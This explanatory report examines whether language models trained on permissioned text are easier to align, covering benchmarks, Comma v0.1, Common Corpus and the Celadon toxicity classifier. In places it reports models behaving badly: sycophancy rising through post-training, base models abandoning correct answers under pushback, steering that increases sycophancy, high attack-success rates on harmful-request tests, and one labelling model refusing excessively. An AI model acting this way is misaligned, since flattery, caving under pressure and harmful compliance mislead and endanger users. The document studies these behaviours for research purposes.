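# Are language models trained on permissioned text easier or harder to align?

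## What permissioned training text is and what alignment means here

A permissioned corpus is training text that its owners or the law allow a developer to use. It can include public-domain works, openly licensed text, text whose authors gave explicit consent, and web pages whose owners have not opted out. Most language models instead learn from a web-scale corpus, which comes mainly from general web crawls that collect pages regardless of their copyright status. Alignment means getting a model to behave as its developers and users intend. Here it covers honesty, toxicity, sycophancy and steerability, all of which researchers can measure. Few experiments directly test how the choice of corpus affects these properties, so most of the evidence comes from related cases.

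### How text becomes an assistant

In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) across a very large amount of unstructured text. According to *The Common Pile v0.1* (2025), which introduced an 8-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text from 30 sources, this stage gives a model the structure of language and broad world knowledge. The result is a base model, which does little besides continue text. In *Don't Blame The Preferences* (2026), Yang, Zehr and colleagues put questions to base models and had to discard replies in which the model simply made up more questions.

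Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. Developers usually begin with supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns from prompts paired with good responses. They then use preference training, in which the model learns from pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Some developers add a last stage that rewards correct answers to problems a program can check. Licence questions arise at every stage, but nearly all of the text is used in pretraining.

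### Four properties of a corpus

People often run together whether a corpus is permissioned, documented, filtered or small. These properties come apart easily.

A developer can't judge a text's content from its permission status. A public-domain book can be racist, and a licence check won't detect that. *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data* (Longpre, Yauney and colleagues, 2023) compared the parts of the Pile, a mixed corpus of 22 sources, and found that the books were the most toxic, profane and sexual part, though they also scored high for quality. Those books weren't chosen for being out of copyright, so the result suggests caution about books in general but doesn't measure how toxic old ones are.

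A documented corpus is one whose sources and contents are public, so outsiders can search it. A corpus can be documented without being permissioned, and Dolma, a web-based corpus from the research institute AI2, is the standard example of people confusing the two. The collection carries an open licence, but that licence covers only its arrangement, because AI2 had no power to relicense the pages inside. Baack, Biderman and colleagues (2025) report in *Towards Best Practices for Open Datasets for LLM Training* that many people mistakenly believe Dolma is openly licensed, meaning that the rights holders let anyone use, change and share it.

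Text can be more or less clearly permissioned. *The German Commons* (Gienapp, 2025) accepts text under CC BY-SA, the share-alike licence that Wikipedia uses, but the builders of KL3M, another permissioned corpus, regard that licence as a legal risk. Even a clear notice can mislead, because a CC BY statement on a web page may cover only a photograph, as Baack and colleagues point out.

Filtering means removing text because of its content. It has little to do with licences and can work badly, as the training text of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, shows. OpenAI gathered pages that Reddit users had linked to and used a blocklist to keep out offensive forums. *RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) later reported that 4.3 percent of the documents scored as toxic, twice the share in an open imitation of the same corpus. GPT-2's training text was 40 gigabytes. The Common Pile,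 a permissioned corpus, is 200 times larger, so permissioned corpora are not always smaller than others.

### How researchers measure the four behaviours

The usual test of honesty is *TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), which contains 817 questions designed to elicit "imitative falsehoods", false answers that a model is likely to give because people often write them. When asked what happens if you crack your knuckles a lot, for example, GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis. Human raters, or a classifier that imitates them, mark each answer as true or false, and a multiple-choice version measures how much probability the model puts on the true options. An answer passes if it asserts nothing false, so a model that replied "No comment" to every question would get full marks for truthfulness. Lin and colleagues therefore score informativeness as well.

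TruthfulQA measures truthfulness rather than honesty, because it compares a model's answers with the world and not with anything inside the model. Of its questions, 437 were chosen by testing candidates on GPT-3 and dropping any it consistently got right. The test also favors models trained on text with fewer superstitions, since a model could pass simply because it never saw the superstition in question. In the 2021 results, the largest models were generally the least truthful and the most informative.

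Toxicity is rude, hateful or demeaning output. To build RealToxicityPrompts, Gehman and colleagues took 100,000 sentences from a web corpus, a quarter from each of four bands of toxicity, and cut them in half. The model being tested completes each first half 25 times. Perspective API, a classifier from Google's Jigsaw unit, scores the toxicity of each completion from 0 to 1. Researchers report the highest score for each prompt, averaged over all prompts, and the share of prompts with at least one completion scoring 0.5 or higher. GPT-2 produced at least one such completion for 48 percent of the non-toxic prompts.

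The classifier is known to rely heavily on swearwords and to overrate the toxicity of text in African American English and of harmless sentences such as "I'm a gay man". To cover the toxic text it misses, Hartvigsen, Gabriel and colleagues (2022) built *ToxiGen*, using GPT-3 to generate 274,186 statements about 13 minority groups. Half are toxic and half benign, and 98.2 percent contain no slur or swearword. Researchers now use ToxiGen in two ways that are easy to confuse. Some give a model the statements as prompts and score the toxicity of what it writes next, while others test whether the model can tell the toxic statements from the benign ones, so a high score is bad in the first case and good in the second.

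Most of the older results rely on scores from Perspective API, which closes on 31 December 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. After that, nobody can use it to score a new model.

Sycophancy is agreeing with or flattering the user at the expense of accuracy. The common opinion-matching test comes from 2022 work by Ethan Perez and colleagues. Each prompt contains a short biography in which the user states a view, followed by a related question, and the score is the share of replies that side with the user. The questions come from surveys of philosophers and language-processing researchers and from a Pew Research Center political quiz. On questions with two options, a score of 50 percent is neutral. Some of the philosophy questions have as many as six options, according to the breakdown in *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability*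 (2026), so chance agreement on those is lower. Because the questions are about opinions, the test measures agreement and cannot show a loss of accuracy. In other tests, the model's correct factual answer is challenged, and the score is how often the model abandons it.

Steerability is how far prompts, post-training or changes to internal activations move a model's behaviour in the intended direction, and how much ability the model loses as a result. The loss matters because a model that produces gibberish also stops being sycophantic. Yang and colleagues took the average difference in activations between answers that agreed with a user and answers that did not, then added it to the model's activations as it wrote. In SmolLM3, a small open model, strong steering raised the sycophancy score from 23.0 to 49.5 out of 100, while coherence fell only from 91.5 to 89.5. The same steering barely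 changed the sycophancy score of OLMo 3, another open model (27.2 to 28.0). These figures are rough because they come from 20 prompts.

Researchers train a linear probe, a simple classifier, on a model's internal activations to test whether a concept such as toxicity can be read from them. High accuracy on new texts means the activations cleanly separate texts with the concept from texts without it, but the model may not use that information.

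### Two opposed expectations

Intuitively, a model trained on fewer bad documents should have less bad behaviour to correct. *Test-Time Detoxification without Training or Learning Anything* (2026) assumes that models inherit toxic behaviour from web-scale data, and there is decent evidence for this. When Gehman and colleagues further pretrained GPT-2 on documents that Perspective API had scored as harmless, the chance of at least one toxic completion from a harmless prompt fell from 48 to 23 percent. Further pretraining on toxic documents instead raised it to 77 percent. TruthfulQA is based on the similar idea that a model repeats the falsehoods its training text made likely.

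A related hope is that people can inspect a known corpus. Gehman and colleagues also inspected GPT-2's training text and found at least 40,000 documents that users had shared on a forum Reddit later quarantined. They had to match the documents against the open imitation because OpenAI's corpus came without web addresses. Documentation helped here, and a licence would have added nothing.

The opposite expectation is that a model which has seen little of something will represent it poorly, and that this makes the model harder to steer away from it. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, give the mechanism. A network has to represent more concepts than it has dimensions, so the directions that stand for different concepts overlap. They define the entanglement of concept *i* as its largest overlap with any other concept:

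E(i) = max over j ≠ i of |v(i) · v(j)|

Here v(i) is the unit vector for concept *i*. A value of 0 means the direction is independent of all the others, and a value of 1 means it lies along the same line as one of them. If toxicity overlaps with a common, harmless concept, pushing the model away from toxicity also damages that concept.

The researchers tested the idea on a toy network that had to learn 12 patterns in 4 dimensions. With N patterns and M dimensions, the largest overlap cannot fall below √((N − M) / ((N − 1)M)), which is 0.43 here. Patterns that were rare in the training data overlapped with others more than average. As they added examples of a rare pattern, its overlap fell towards the level of the rest, about 0.8. This result may not carry over to toxicity in a real model, but the researchers then mixed posts from the forum 4chan into a real model's pretraining text, and toxicity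 became easier to remove.

These expectations conflict less than they seem to, because one concerns what a base model writes when left alone and the other concerns what happens once somebody intervenes. Longpre and colleagues found some support for both. Heavier toxicity filtering made their models produce less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. The answer may also differ by subject. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026) cites several studies in which toxic data made models easier to align, but reports that removing medical text token by token improved control in one case.

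The licence is not part of either argument. If permission affects alignment, it does so by changing which text the model is trained on, or because permissioned projects tend to publish what they used.

### What else differs between two corpora

The obvious confound is the amount of text. Gienapp's corpus, the largest openly licensed collection of German text, has 154.56 billion tokens. In *DataComp-LM*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) pooled 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, the public web archive. That is more than 1,500 times as many, although their final filtered training set had 3.8 trillion. The effects of amount are also hard to separate from those of content. The strictest toxicity filter that Longpre and colleagues tried left 61 percent of the corpus and lowered question-answering performance by 2.7 percent, but they could not rule out that the drop came merely from training on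 less text.

Permissioned text also differs in subject matter, with a large share of law, science, government and old books. The same study shows that the subject mix can affect how toxic a model's output is. Removing the books from the Pile, 7 percent of the data, cut toxic output by about 6 percent, while removing Wikipedia, 2 percent of the data, raised it by about 4 percent.

Public-domain books are also mostly old. Longpre and colleagues trained models on web snapshots from 2013, 2016, 2019 and 2022 and found that performance dropped when the test was older or newer than the pretraining text. Fine-tuning on text from the test's period did not repair the drop. Those gaps were a few years, but the gap between public-domain books and a modern test can be most of a century. TruthfulQA, for example, includes questions about 9/11.

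Builders also filter the text after checking its licences. Gienapp, for example, ran quality filters and removed duplicates. In experiments by Longpre and colleagues, quality filters improved most of the models' abilities but also made their output more toxic. If a permissioned model is more toxic than expected, its quality filter may be the cause.

Post-training is probably the most troublesome of these, at least for sycophancy. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found that people tend to prefer responses that match their own views, and they attributed sycophancy partly to preference data. Yang and colleagues measured three open models at every stage of training. The table gives the percentage of replies that sided with the user on the opinion-matching test.

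| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |

All the numbers in a row come from the same pretraining run, yet the score rises by about 20 points. Anyone comparing two finished assistants with different post-training could easily mistake that rise for an effect of the corpus. Other companies' models also wrote much of the fine-tuning data, so their habits can enter a model whose pretraining text was fully permissioned.

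Testing only base models does not entirely solve this. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) found that every base model they tested already gave weight to a wrong claim placed in the question, but that base models largely kept their answer when a user merely objected to it. Yang and colleagues, however, found that base models were the most likely to abandon a correct answer under pushback, at rates of 59 to 78 percent. Yao's team recorded the model's choice among lettered options, while Yang's team let the models write freely, argued back with escalating rebuttals and had another model judge the result. Base models often write malformed replies in free conversation, so the lettered options seem the more reliable way to test them.

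The best remedy is to train a matched twin, a second model with the same architecture and compute but different text. *DataComp-LM* does this on a large scale, fixing the whole training recipe and varying only the data. Changing only the details of the quality filter raised a 7-billion-parameter model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, from 35 to 44 percent. But a matched twin measures only the combined effect of all the differences in the text. If one corpus is permissioned and is also older, smaller and contains more statutes, the comparison cannot separate the effects of these differences.

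## Comma v0.1: a model trained on openly licensed text

Comma v0.1 is a pair of 7-billion-parameter base models trained only on text that their builders believed anyone may use, change and share. Nikhil Kandpal, Brian Lester, Colin Raffel and colleagues released the models in June 2025, along with the Common Pile, the corpus they were trained on. They also compared the corpus with six others under controlled conditions, which is rare. But they measured ability, and there is very little evidence about how Comma behaves.

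### What the builders counted as open

*The Common Pile v0.1* describes a dataset limited to text that is in the public domain or whose licence meets the Open Definition, a standard from the Open Knowledge Foundation. CC BY, CC BY-SA and the MIT licence meet this standard, but licences that forbid commercial use or adaptation do not. The paper concedes that an author who chose an open licence may never have thought about AI training, so such a licence is weaker than explicit consent.

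The hard part of building the dataset was "licence laundering", where somebody reposts a copyrighted work under a licence they had no right to give. Because of it, the builders left out whole collections, including OpenAlex, an index of scholarly papers, and YouTube Commons, a set of video transcripts. For YouTube, they picked more than 2,000 channels by hand and transcribed 470,000 hours of speech. For the web, they searched 52 Common Crawl snapshots for Creative Commons notices, then manually checked the 1,000 largest sites. They kept only 537, because on many of the others the licence did not cover all of the text. The model card, *Comma v0.1-2T*, still does not guarantee that every document was openly licensed.

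The builders also tried to exclude text written by language models, because it is legally unsettled whether anyone can put an open licence on the output of a model trained on unlicensed text. The rule matters for alignment too, since it should keep other assistants' style and behaviour out of the corpus. But it was not fully applied, as the list of included datasets contains HH-RLHF, which consists of conversations between people and Anthropic's models.

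Small differences in licence rules can greatly change what a corpus contains. KL3M, whose builders reject CC BY-SA text, holds 3 terabytes and consists almost entirely of government documents. The same rule would have excluded Wikipedia and the question-and-answer site StackExchange from Comma's training data. Together with Wikipedia's sister sites, they make up 22 percent of Comma's main training mix.

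Sewon Min and colleagues had earlier tried to avoid the choice between safe text and useful text with SILO, a model they built in 2023. They trained it on the Open License Corpus (OLC), which has 0.85 terabytes of low-risk text from 12 sources. They kept riskier text in a separate datastore that the model retrieved from as it generated output, so an operator could delete a work without retraining the model. OLC still included conversations from the forum Hacker News, which has no open licence.

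Open licences also made it easier to document the corpus. Copyright complaints had led to takedowns of the Pile, the older mixed corpus, but Kandpal's team could publish their text, code, mixing weights and model checkpoints. EleutherAI, the research group that announced *The Common Pile v0.1*, reports that researchers at some companies say lawsuits are why they can't publish work on training data. Open licences can therefore help outsiders study a model even if they don't improve its behaviour.

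### From raw text to training mix

The raw collection is 7.6 terabytes, of which 4.8 are source code. Filtering cut it to 1.84 terabytes, roughly 460 billion tokens. For most sources of prose, the builders kept only documents that a classifier judged to be English, and they dropped scanned books and patents with too many misread characters. They removed only the web pages that a quality classifier scored very low, replaced email addresses and phone numbers with placeholders, and stripped boilerplate. Finally, they removed near-copies, treating two documents as duplicates if they shared more than 90 percent of their 20-word sequences. Separate filters for code kept only well-documented or educational files in 15 programming languages.

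The builders also screened for toxicity with two small classifiers trained on a public set of labelled online comments. Because of this filtering, Comma cannot be used to isolate the effect of a licence rule. The screening covered only 12 of the 29 sources other than the code collection, including the web pages, YouTube transcripts, court decisions and one large set of pre-1929 books. It skipped StackExchange, Wikipedia, British parliamentary debates and the books from Project Gutenberg. Classifiers of this kind also tend to fail on old text. The published sizes reflect all the filters combined, so readers cannot tell how much toxic text the builders removed.

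To decide how to weight the sources, the builders trained a separate 1.7-billion-parameter model on each one that was large enough, and found that a source's size had little to do with the resulting model's quality. They then set the weights by hand, training Comma on some sources six times and on only a quarter of the text in others.

| Kind of text | Size after filtering (GB) | Share of Comma's main mix |
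|---|---|---|
| Patents | 661 | 4.1% |
| Scientific papers | 352 | 34.4% |
| Source code | 260 | 13.0% |
| Public-domain books | 138 | 2.1% |
| Forums (StackExchange, GitHub threads, Ubuntu chat) | 135 | 20.3% |
| Court, parliamentary and government documents | 128 | 4.4% |
| Wikis | 71 | 10.0% |
| Creative Commons web pages | 58 | 8.7% |

Comma was trained mostly on science, software and reference works. Old books make up 2 percent of the mix, as the last column shows. The builders date about half of the Common Pile to 2020 or later, so the age of the text is a minor confound here, though it is a serious one for some permissioned corpora.

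Datasets for specific tasks make up about half a percent of the main mix and 4.6 percent of the mix in a short final phase on high-quality text. Some of these are post-training data, including HH-RLHF, whose conversations are rated for helpfulness and harmlessness, and OpenAssistant, whose conversations were written by volunteers. The task datasets also include the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA. The published repetition counts add up to 16 passes through these datasets in the longer Comma run. Unless filtering removed the TruthfulQA questions, Comma's score on them would partly measure memory, so researchers will need a different benchmark to test its truthfulness.

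### Seven corpora, one recipe

To compare seven corpora fairly, the builders trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each, with the same architecture and 28 billion tokens every time. Besides the Common Pile, three of the corpora were permissioned or meant to be: OLC, KL3M and Common Corpus, a multilingual collection about as large as the Common Pile. The other three were the Pile and two web corpora, the lightly filtered OSCAR and the heavily filtered FineWeb. The benchmark ARC consists of school science questions. HellaSwag tests whether a model can pick the sentence that best continues a description of an everyday scene, PIQA tests knowledge of how to do practical tasks, and CommonsenseQA tests general common sense. The scores are percentages.

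| Corpus | ARC | MMLU | HellaSwag | PIQA | CommonsenseQA | Average of 7 tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| KL3M | 31.8 | 26.3 | 29.9 | 58.2 | 26.8 | 36.2 |
| OLC | 33.1 | 27.5 | 33.8 | 59.4 | 27.7 | 37.3 |
| Common Corpus | 34.2 | 27.0 | 33.6 | 61.0 | 26.4 | 37.6 |
| Comma | 38.0 | 29.5 | 39.9 | 65.8 | 29.6 | 40.8 |
| The Pile | 37.0 | 27.8 | 35.8 | 66.8 | 31.5 | 39.6 |
| OSCAR | 35.4 | 27.6 | 40.8 | 69.7 | 32.1 | 40.9 |
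| FineWeb | 38.0 | 29.1 | 48.2 | 73.4 | 33.6 | 43.7 |

Comma's corpus did best on MMLU, but its lead of 0.4 points means little on a test where guessing gets 25 percent. It tied with FineWeb on ARC and trailed it by about 8 points on both HellaSwag and PIQA and by 4 on CommonsenseQA. According to the paper's main text, Comma also trailed the Pile on HellaSwag, but the scores in the appendix show Comma ahead by 4 points.

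On average, Comma scored 4.6 points above KL3M and 2.9 points below FineWeb. It beat all three permissioned rivals on every test, so what a corpus contains matters a great deal even among corpora with similar licences. The task datasets explain little of Comma's lead over these rivals, since removing them lowered its average only from 40.8 to 40.0. EleutherAI attributes FineWeb's lead to its larger starting pool, which let its builders be far more selective. If that is right, licence restrictions reduce a model's ability mainly by leaving less text to choose from.

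Comma's corpus did less well in a longer test. In *open-sci-ref-0.02*, Nezhurina, Raj and colleagues (2025) trained models of four sizes on nine corpora with a single recipe. At 1.7 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, the model trained on Comma's corpus averaged 0.50 across 11 tests, against 0.57 for FineWeb-Edu, a version of FineWeb filtered for educational value, and 0.47 for the English part of Common Corpus. The gap with FineWeb-Edu was again large on HellaSwag, 0.53 against 0.67, but the two were level on MMLU. At every size, Comma's corpus and Common Corpus scored below all the curated corpora with mixed or unspecified licences. A third permissioned corpus, MixtureVitae, which contains a lot of instruction and reasoning data, reached 0.56. Nezhurina and colleagues conclude that licensing status alone doesn't predict performance, which is consistent with the smaller experiment.

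### Comma against Llama

At full scale, the builders trained two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. They compared both with models of the same size and token budget trained on unlicensed text, including Meta's Llama 1 and Llama 2. HumanEval and MBPP are programming tests, and SocialIQA asks about people's motives and reactions in social situations.

| Test | Comma 1T | Llama 1 | Comma 2T | Llama 2 |
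|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 42.4 | 34.8 | 49.8 | 45.8 |
| ARC-Challenge | 52.8 | 44.5 | 45.8 | 48.5 |
| HellaSwag | 62.6 | 76.2 | 64.4 | 76.2 |
| PIQA | 70.8 | 77.2 | 72.5 | 76.7 |
| CommonsenseQA | 59.4 | 61.8 | 64.0 | 62.8 |
| SocialIQA | 50.8 | 50.3 | 52.3 | 50.8 |
| HumanEval | 36.5 | 19.9 | 44.2 | 26.1 |
| MBPP | 35.5 | 27.9 | 41.5 | 28.5 |
| Average of 11 tests | 54.7 | 53.4 | 57.4 | 55.8 |

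Comma has the higher average in both pairs, but only because of the two programming tests. Without them, Llama 1 leads by 59.9 to 58.9 and Llama 2 by 62.1 to 60.6. Both Llama models also date from 2023. Qwen3 8B, which the builders included as a modern reference, averages 71.3 after training on 36 trillion tokens. Still, the builders had asked whether permitted text could produce a competent model at all, and Comma shows that it can.

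The corpus did not have a second trillion tokens of fresh text for the 2-trillion-token run, so the builders went through the same mix twice. Sources with six passes in the main phase and two in the final phase, including open textbooks and news, therefore got 16 in total. The builders warn that this is probably not the best 2-trillion-token model their corpus could produce. On ARC-Challenge, the longer run scored 7 points lower than the shorter one. Repetition may be the cause, although the batch size and learning rate also changed.

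The order of the training text made little difference to the average score. The first third of another 1-trillion-token run used the largest sources, mainly patents (67 percent) and pre-1929 books (19 percent), and the best material came at the end. This model scored 53.5 on average, compared with 53.6 for the main run before its final checkpoints were averaged together.

### Little everyday talk

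Comma's builders attribute its weak HellaSwag scores to its training data. Other researchers had found that performance on that test depends most on certain kinds of text, such as personal blogs, tutorials, and pages about hobbies and sports. The Common Pile has little of this text because people who write personal blogs rarely attach a licence, and without one their writing stays under copyright, whereas science publishers, governments, wikis and programmers attach licences routinely. The corpus does contain conversation, but much of it concerns software, and transcribed video, which includes personal vlogs, is only 0.5 percent of the mix.

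This could matter for an assistant, though the reasons given here are inferences, not findings. People ask assistants about quarrels, recipes, illnesses and bad days at work. A model that has read few ordinary accounts of such things may misjudge what users want or how they will react to a reply. A model that has seldom read flattery, insults or sarcasm may also be harder to steer away from them, by the argument about rare concepts. But a corpus with little small talk also has few examples of people telling each other what they want to hear, so the base model might flatter less to begin with.

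SocialIQA is the closest test of this worry, and it gives the worry little support. Comma scored slightly higher than Llama on it at both budgets. Picking the right answer about a stranger's feelings isn't the same skill as responding well to a user, but if Comma had learned no social knowledge, it should have scored lower than Llama.

### Evidence about behaviour

Kandpal's team did not test Comma for toxicity, truthfulness or sycophancy in the paper or its appendices. According to the model card, Comma is a base model with no alignment training or guardrails, and it may reflect social biases in its data. The project's list of releases, common-pile's *Comma v0.1 Artifacts* (2025), includes the two base models and their training text but no assistant. EleutherAI has expressed interest in openly licensed post-training data to make Comma more useful, but such data is scarce.

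The best behavioural evidence comes from a rival project, *MixtureVitae* (Nguyen, May and colleagues, 2025), which ran safety tests on 1.7-billion-parameter models that differed only in their training corpus. The table gives the attack success rate, the percentage of prompts that drew a harmful reply. Do-Not-Answer contains questions a responsible assistant should decline, and AdvBench contains direct requests for harmful help. Nemotron is a filtered web corpus from Nvidia.

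| Test | Comma | Nemotron | Common Corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | 9.0 | 10.2 | 12.8 |
| Do-Not-Answer | 24.7 | 21.0 | 21.6 |
| AdvBench | 92.1 | 85.8 | 70.6 |

Comma has the lowest rate on ToxiGen and the highest on the other two. On both ToxiGen and AdvBench, the model trained on web text falls between the two trained on permissioned text, which is hard to reconcile with an effect of the licence itself. The AdvBench figures are also difficult to interpret because none of these models had learned to refuse, so a high rate may only mean that a model followed instructions well. Comma's corpus contains some instruction data, which might have helped it comply.

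Nguyen and colleagues also ran IFEval, a crude measure of steerability by prompt that checks whether a model obeys simple verifiable instructions, such as a word limit. Comma scored 0.19, while models trained on web corpora with the same token budget scored between 0.09 and 0.20. Every model performs poorly at this size, but training on permissioned text did not put Comma at a disadvantage.

There was one further Comma model in 2026, though a smaller one with a narrow purpose. He, Hayase and colleagues (2026), in *Anchored Decoding*, trained TinyComma, with 1.8 billion parameters, on 169.5 billion tokens from the Common Pile. They use it to stop a stronger model from reciting copyrighted books. As in SILO, a permissioned model works alongside riskier material at run time, but here the riskier material is a second model. At each step both models assign probabilities to the next token, and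 the method blends them:

p(token) ∝ p_safe(token)^w × p_risky(token)^(1 − w)

The method picks the smallest weight w, between 0 and 1, that keeps the blend within a set distance of the safe model. The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution departs from another. When the models roughly agree, w is close to 0 and the blend is nearly identical to the stronger model. When the stronger model suddenly assigns a very high probability to a word that TinyComma rates as unlikely, which often means it is reproducing memorised text, w rises. Any divergence allowance left unused at one step carries over to later steps, and a prompt that looks memorised, such as the first line of a famous novel, starts with a smaller allowance. Across six pairs of models, the method closed up to 75 percent of the gap in copying between the risky model and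 the safe one, with little loss of fluency or factual accuracy.

He et al. suggest that the same method could keep a strong model close to any trusted reference model. In principle, that includes one chosen for politeness or truthfulness. TinyComma is trusted on copying because it was not trained on most of the books in question. This gives no assurance about toxicity, since the Common Pile's toxicity screening skipped more than half of its sources.

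## Common Corpus: toxic content in public-domain text

The French company PleIAs built Common Corpus, a permissioned corpus of about two trillion tokens. *Common Corpus* (Langlais, Chizhov and colleagues, 2026) reports that digitised books and newspapers supply 886 billion of those tokens, or 44 percent, including 199 billion from US newspapers. Most of the rest comes from government documents, source code and scientific papers. Old books were only 2 percent of Comma's main training mix, so Common Corpus is much better for studying the effects of old text.

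Common Corpus's claim to hold only permitted text is disputed. *The KL3M Data Project* (Bommarito, Bommarito and Katz, 2025) reports that a brief look found a significant amount of copyrighted or restrictively licensed material. The corpus also includes 192 billion tokens from OpenAlex and transcripts of 2 million YouTube videos, and the Common Pile's builders had rejected both of those sources because of licence laundering. The old books and newspapers have a stronger legal basis, and most of the concern about toxicity is about them.

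### How expired copyright selects for old prejudice

Copyright expires with time, regardless of what a text contains. PleIAs accepted works by non-US authors 70 years after the author's death and works by US authors 95 years after publication. For works with unknown authors and collective works such as newspapers, PleIAs accepted only titles from before 1884. Where an established library had already cleared a collection, PleIAs relied on the library's decision, and some of the US newspapers are from as late as 1963.

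Most of the historical texts are from the 18th and 19th centuries, and were ordinary reading when racial hierarchy was a respectable opinion. One newspaper passage in the collection describes the social register of the Osage as "considerably diluted with Indian blood". The public-domain requirement excludes most of the later writing that argues against such views. A web crawl also contains plenty of racism, but it includes decades of objections to it.

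Langlais and colleagues accept that many of these texts do not meet modern ethical standards and that a model trained on them would reproduce harmful language, so they needed a filter.

### Web classifiers on scanned newspapers

In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tested a public toxicity classifier, trained on web text, on a sample of the corpus and found that many of the highest-scoring passages were harmless. On a scale from 0 to 1, a passage from Deuteronomy about which meat the Israelites may eat scored 0.99, probably because the language is archaic. A French text that quotes the inscription on a church bell, mostly in capital letters and with accents garbled by scanning, scored 0.97. Another high-scoring passage ran together advice on managing railway workers, an advertisement for baking powder and a notice about the census. The researchers attribute its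 score to the words "fear, hate and strike" and "army".

These examples are hand-picked, so they don't give an error rate. All of them are false alarms, but misses could be just as common. PleIAs' announcement, *Detoxifying the Commons*, points out that most classifiers never learned to detect the kinds of prejudice common in past centuries. The Common Pile's toxicity screening used classifiers of this kind, so it may likewise have thrown out harmless old books and kept racist ones.

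### Labelling two million passages

Arnett's team needed labelled examples to train their own classifier. They chose five dimensions of harm: bias about race or origin, bias about gender or sexuality, bias about religion, bias about disability, and violence and abuse. Each passage gets a score from 0 to 3 on each dimension. A 0 means the text contains no such harm or reports it neutrally, a 1 means it implies a bias, a 2 means it states one openly, and a 3 means it promotes hatred, calls for violence or argues that one group is superior.

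The researchers compared three language models as labellers, using only 15 passages that people had labelled. Claude 3 Haiku refused most often and scored too high, GPT-3.5 scored too low, and Llama 3.1 came closest to the human scores. The researchers then used Llama 3.1 to create the dataset ToxicCommons by labelling two million passages in nine languages, from 13 collections of books and newspapers.

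Fifteen passages is a small basis for two million labels, and some of the human scores are odd. A keep-fit column that urges women to stay slender got a 3 for gender bias, the score meant for overt hatred. A report of a brawl that calls the men involved "drunken Indians" and "red men" got a 0 for both race and origin, although the annotators noted that the description was derogatory and offensive. They had also agreed to ignore slurs, so that the labels would capture attitudes rather than vocabulary. This is a sensible way to avoid the web classifier's failures, but it means a passage can score 0 and still teach a model a slur.

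Violence was by far the most common problem, partly because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event. On each of the other four dimensions, generally fewer than 5 percent of passages scored above 0. In every collection, 0 to 3 percent of passages scored 3. Most old print therefore appears harmless by this standard, though 1 percent of 886 billion tokens is still almost 9 billion.

### Celadon

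Running Llama over the whole corpus would have been too slow. Llama took 205 minutes to label 100,000 passages on one high-end graphics processor, while Celadon, the small classifier that the team trained to imitate it, took 5 minutes. Celadon has about 140 million parameters and five output layers, one for each dimension.

The training set had 640,808 passages. The researchers kept every passage they could with a score above 0 on any dimension and added an equal number of clean ones, which implies that at least 16 percent of the two million passages scored above 0 on something. Even after this balancing, high scores were rare on any single dimension, and a classifier can do well on rare categories by never predicting them. To discourage this, the training procedure gives each score *i* a weight that depends on how often the classifier gets it wrong:

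w(i) = C × log(1 + E(i)) / Σ log(1 + E(k)), summed over all scores k

Here C is the number of possible scores (four), and E(i) is the number of passages that wrongly received score *i* or should have received it but did not. Training therefore gives more weight to mistakes on scores with many errors. The logarithm keeps any one score from dominating.

The team tested Celadon on about 133,000 passages it had not trained on. The table compares its accuracy with the share of training passages that scored 0, which is roughly the accuracy of a classifier that always answers 0. Weighted accuracy adjusts for how common each score is. All figures are percentages. The paper gives all five sets of results the same heading, so the rows here are labeled on the assumption that the results follow the order of its other tables.

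| Dimension | Always answering 0 | Celadon's accuracy | Weighted accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Race and origin | 93.4 | 95.1 | 73.4 |
| Gender and sexuality | 92.7 | 95.5 | 71.4 |
| Religion | 87.8 | 93.1 | 72.9 |
| Disability | 97.9 | 98.5 | 69.7 |
| Violence | 63.8 | 79.9 | 74.5 |

Celadon's plain accuracy figures are high but mean little, as Arnett and colleagues warn. On race and origin, Celadon is less than 2 points more accurate than always answering 0. The weighted figures, around 70 to 75 percent, are a fairer guide. When Celadon is wrong, it tends to score a passage one step too low, which suits builders who worry about losing text. All of these figures measure agreement with Llama, and the team could not afford to check a large sample against human judgement.

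### Delete, warn or rewrite

Celadon's five scores add up to a total between 0 and 15, and the total decides what happens to the passage.

| Total score | Category | Treatment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 3, with no single score of 3 | No toxicity | Keep unchanged |
| 4 to 6, or a single 3 and nothing else | Mild | Add a content warning |
| 7 or more | Toxic | Rewrite |

These thresholds are lenient. A passage with the maximum score for both racism and violence totals 6, so it counts as mild and stays in the corpus with a warning in front. A passage must score on at least three of the five dimensions to reach 7. According to PleIAs, about 1 percent of the data was toxic enough to be rewritten.

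Llama 3.1 writes the warnings in the language of the passage. Its prompt includes the definitions of the five dimensions but not Celadon's scores. It may reply that the passage is fine, and that reply also goes into the corpus. These pairs of passages and responses are meant to teach a model trained on them to reason about harmful content. For the worst passages, Llama removes the toxicity and tries to preserve the style and wording. If nothing in a passage is worth saving, it writes the opposite of the original message.

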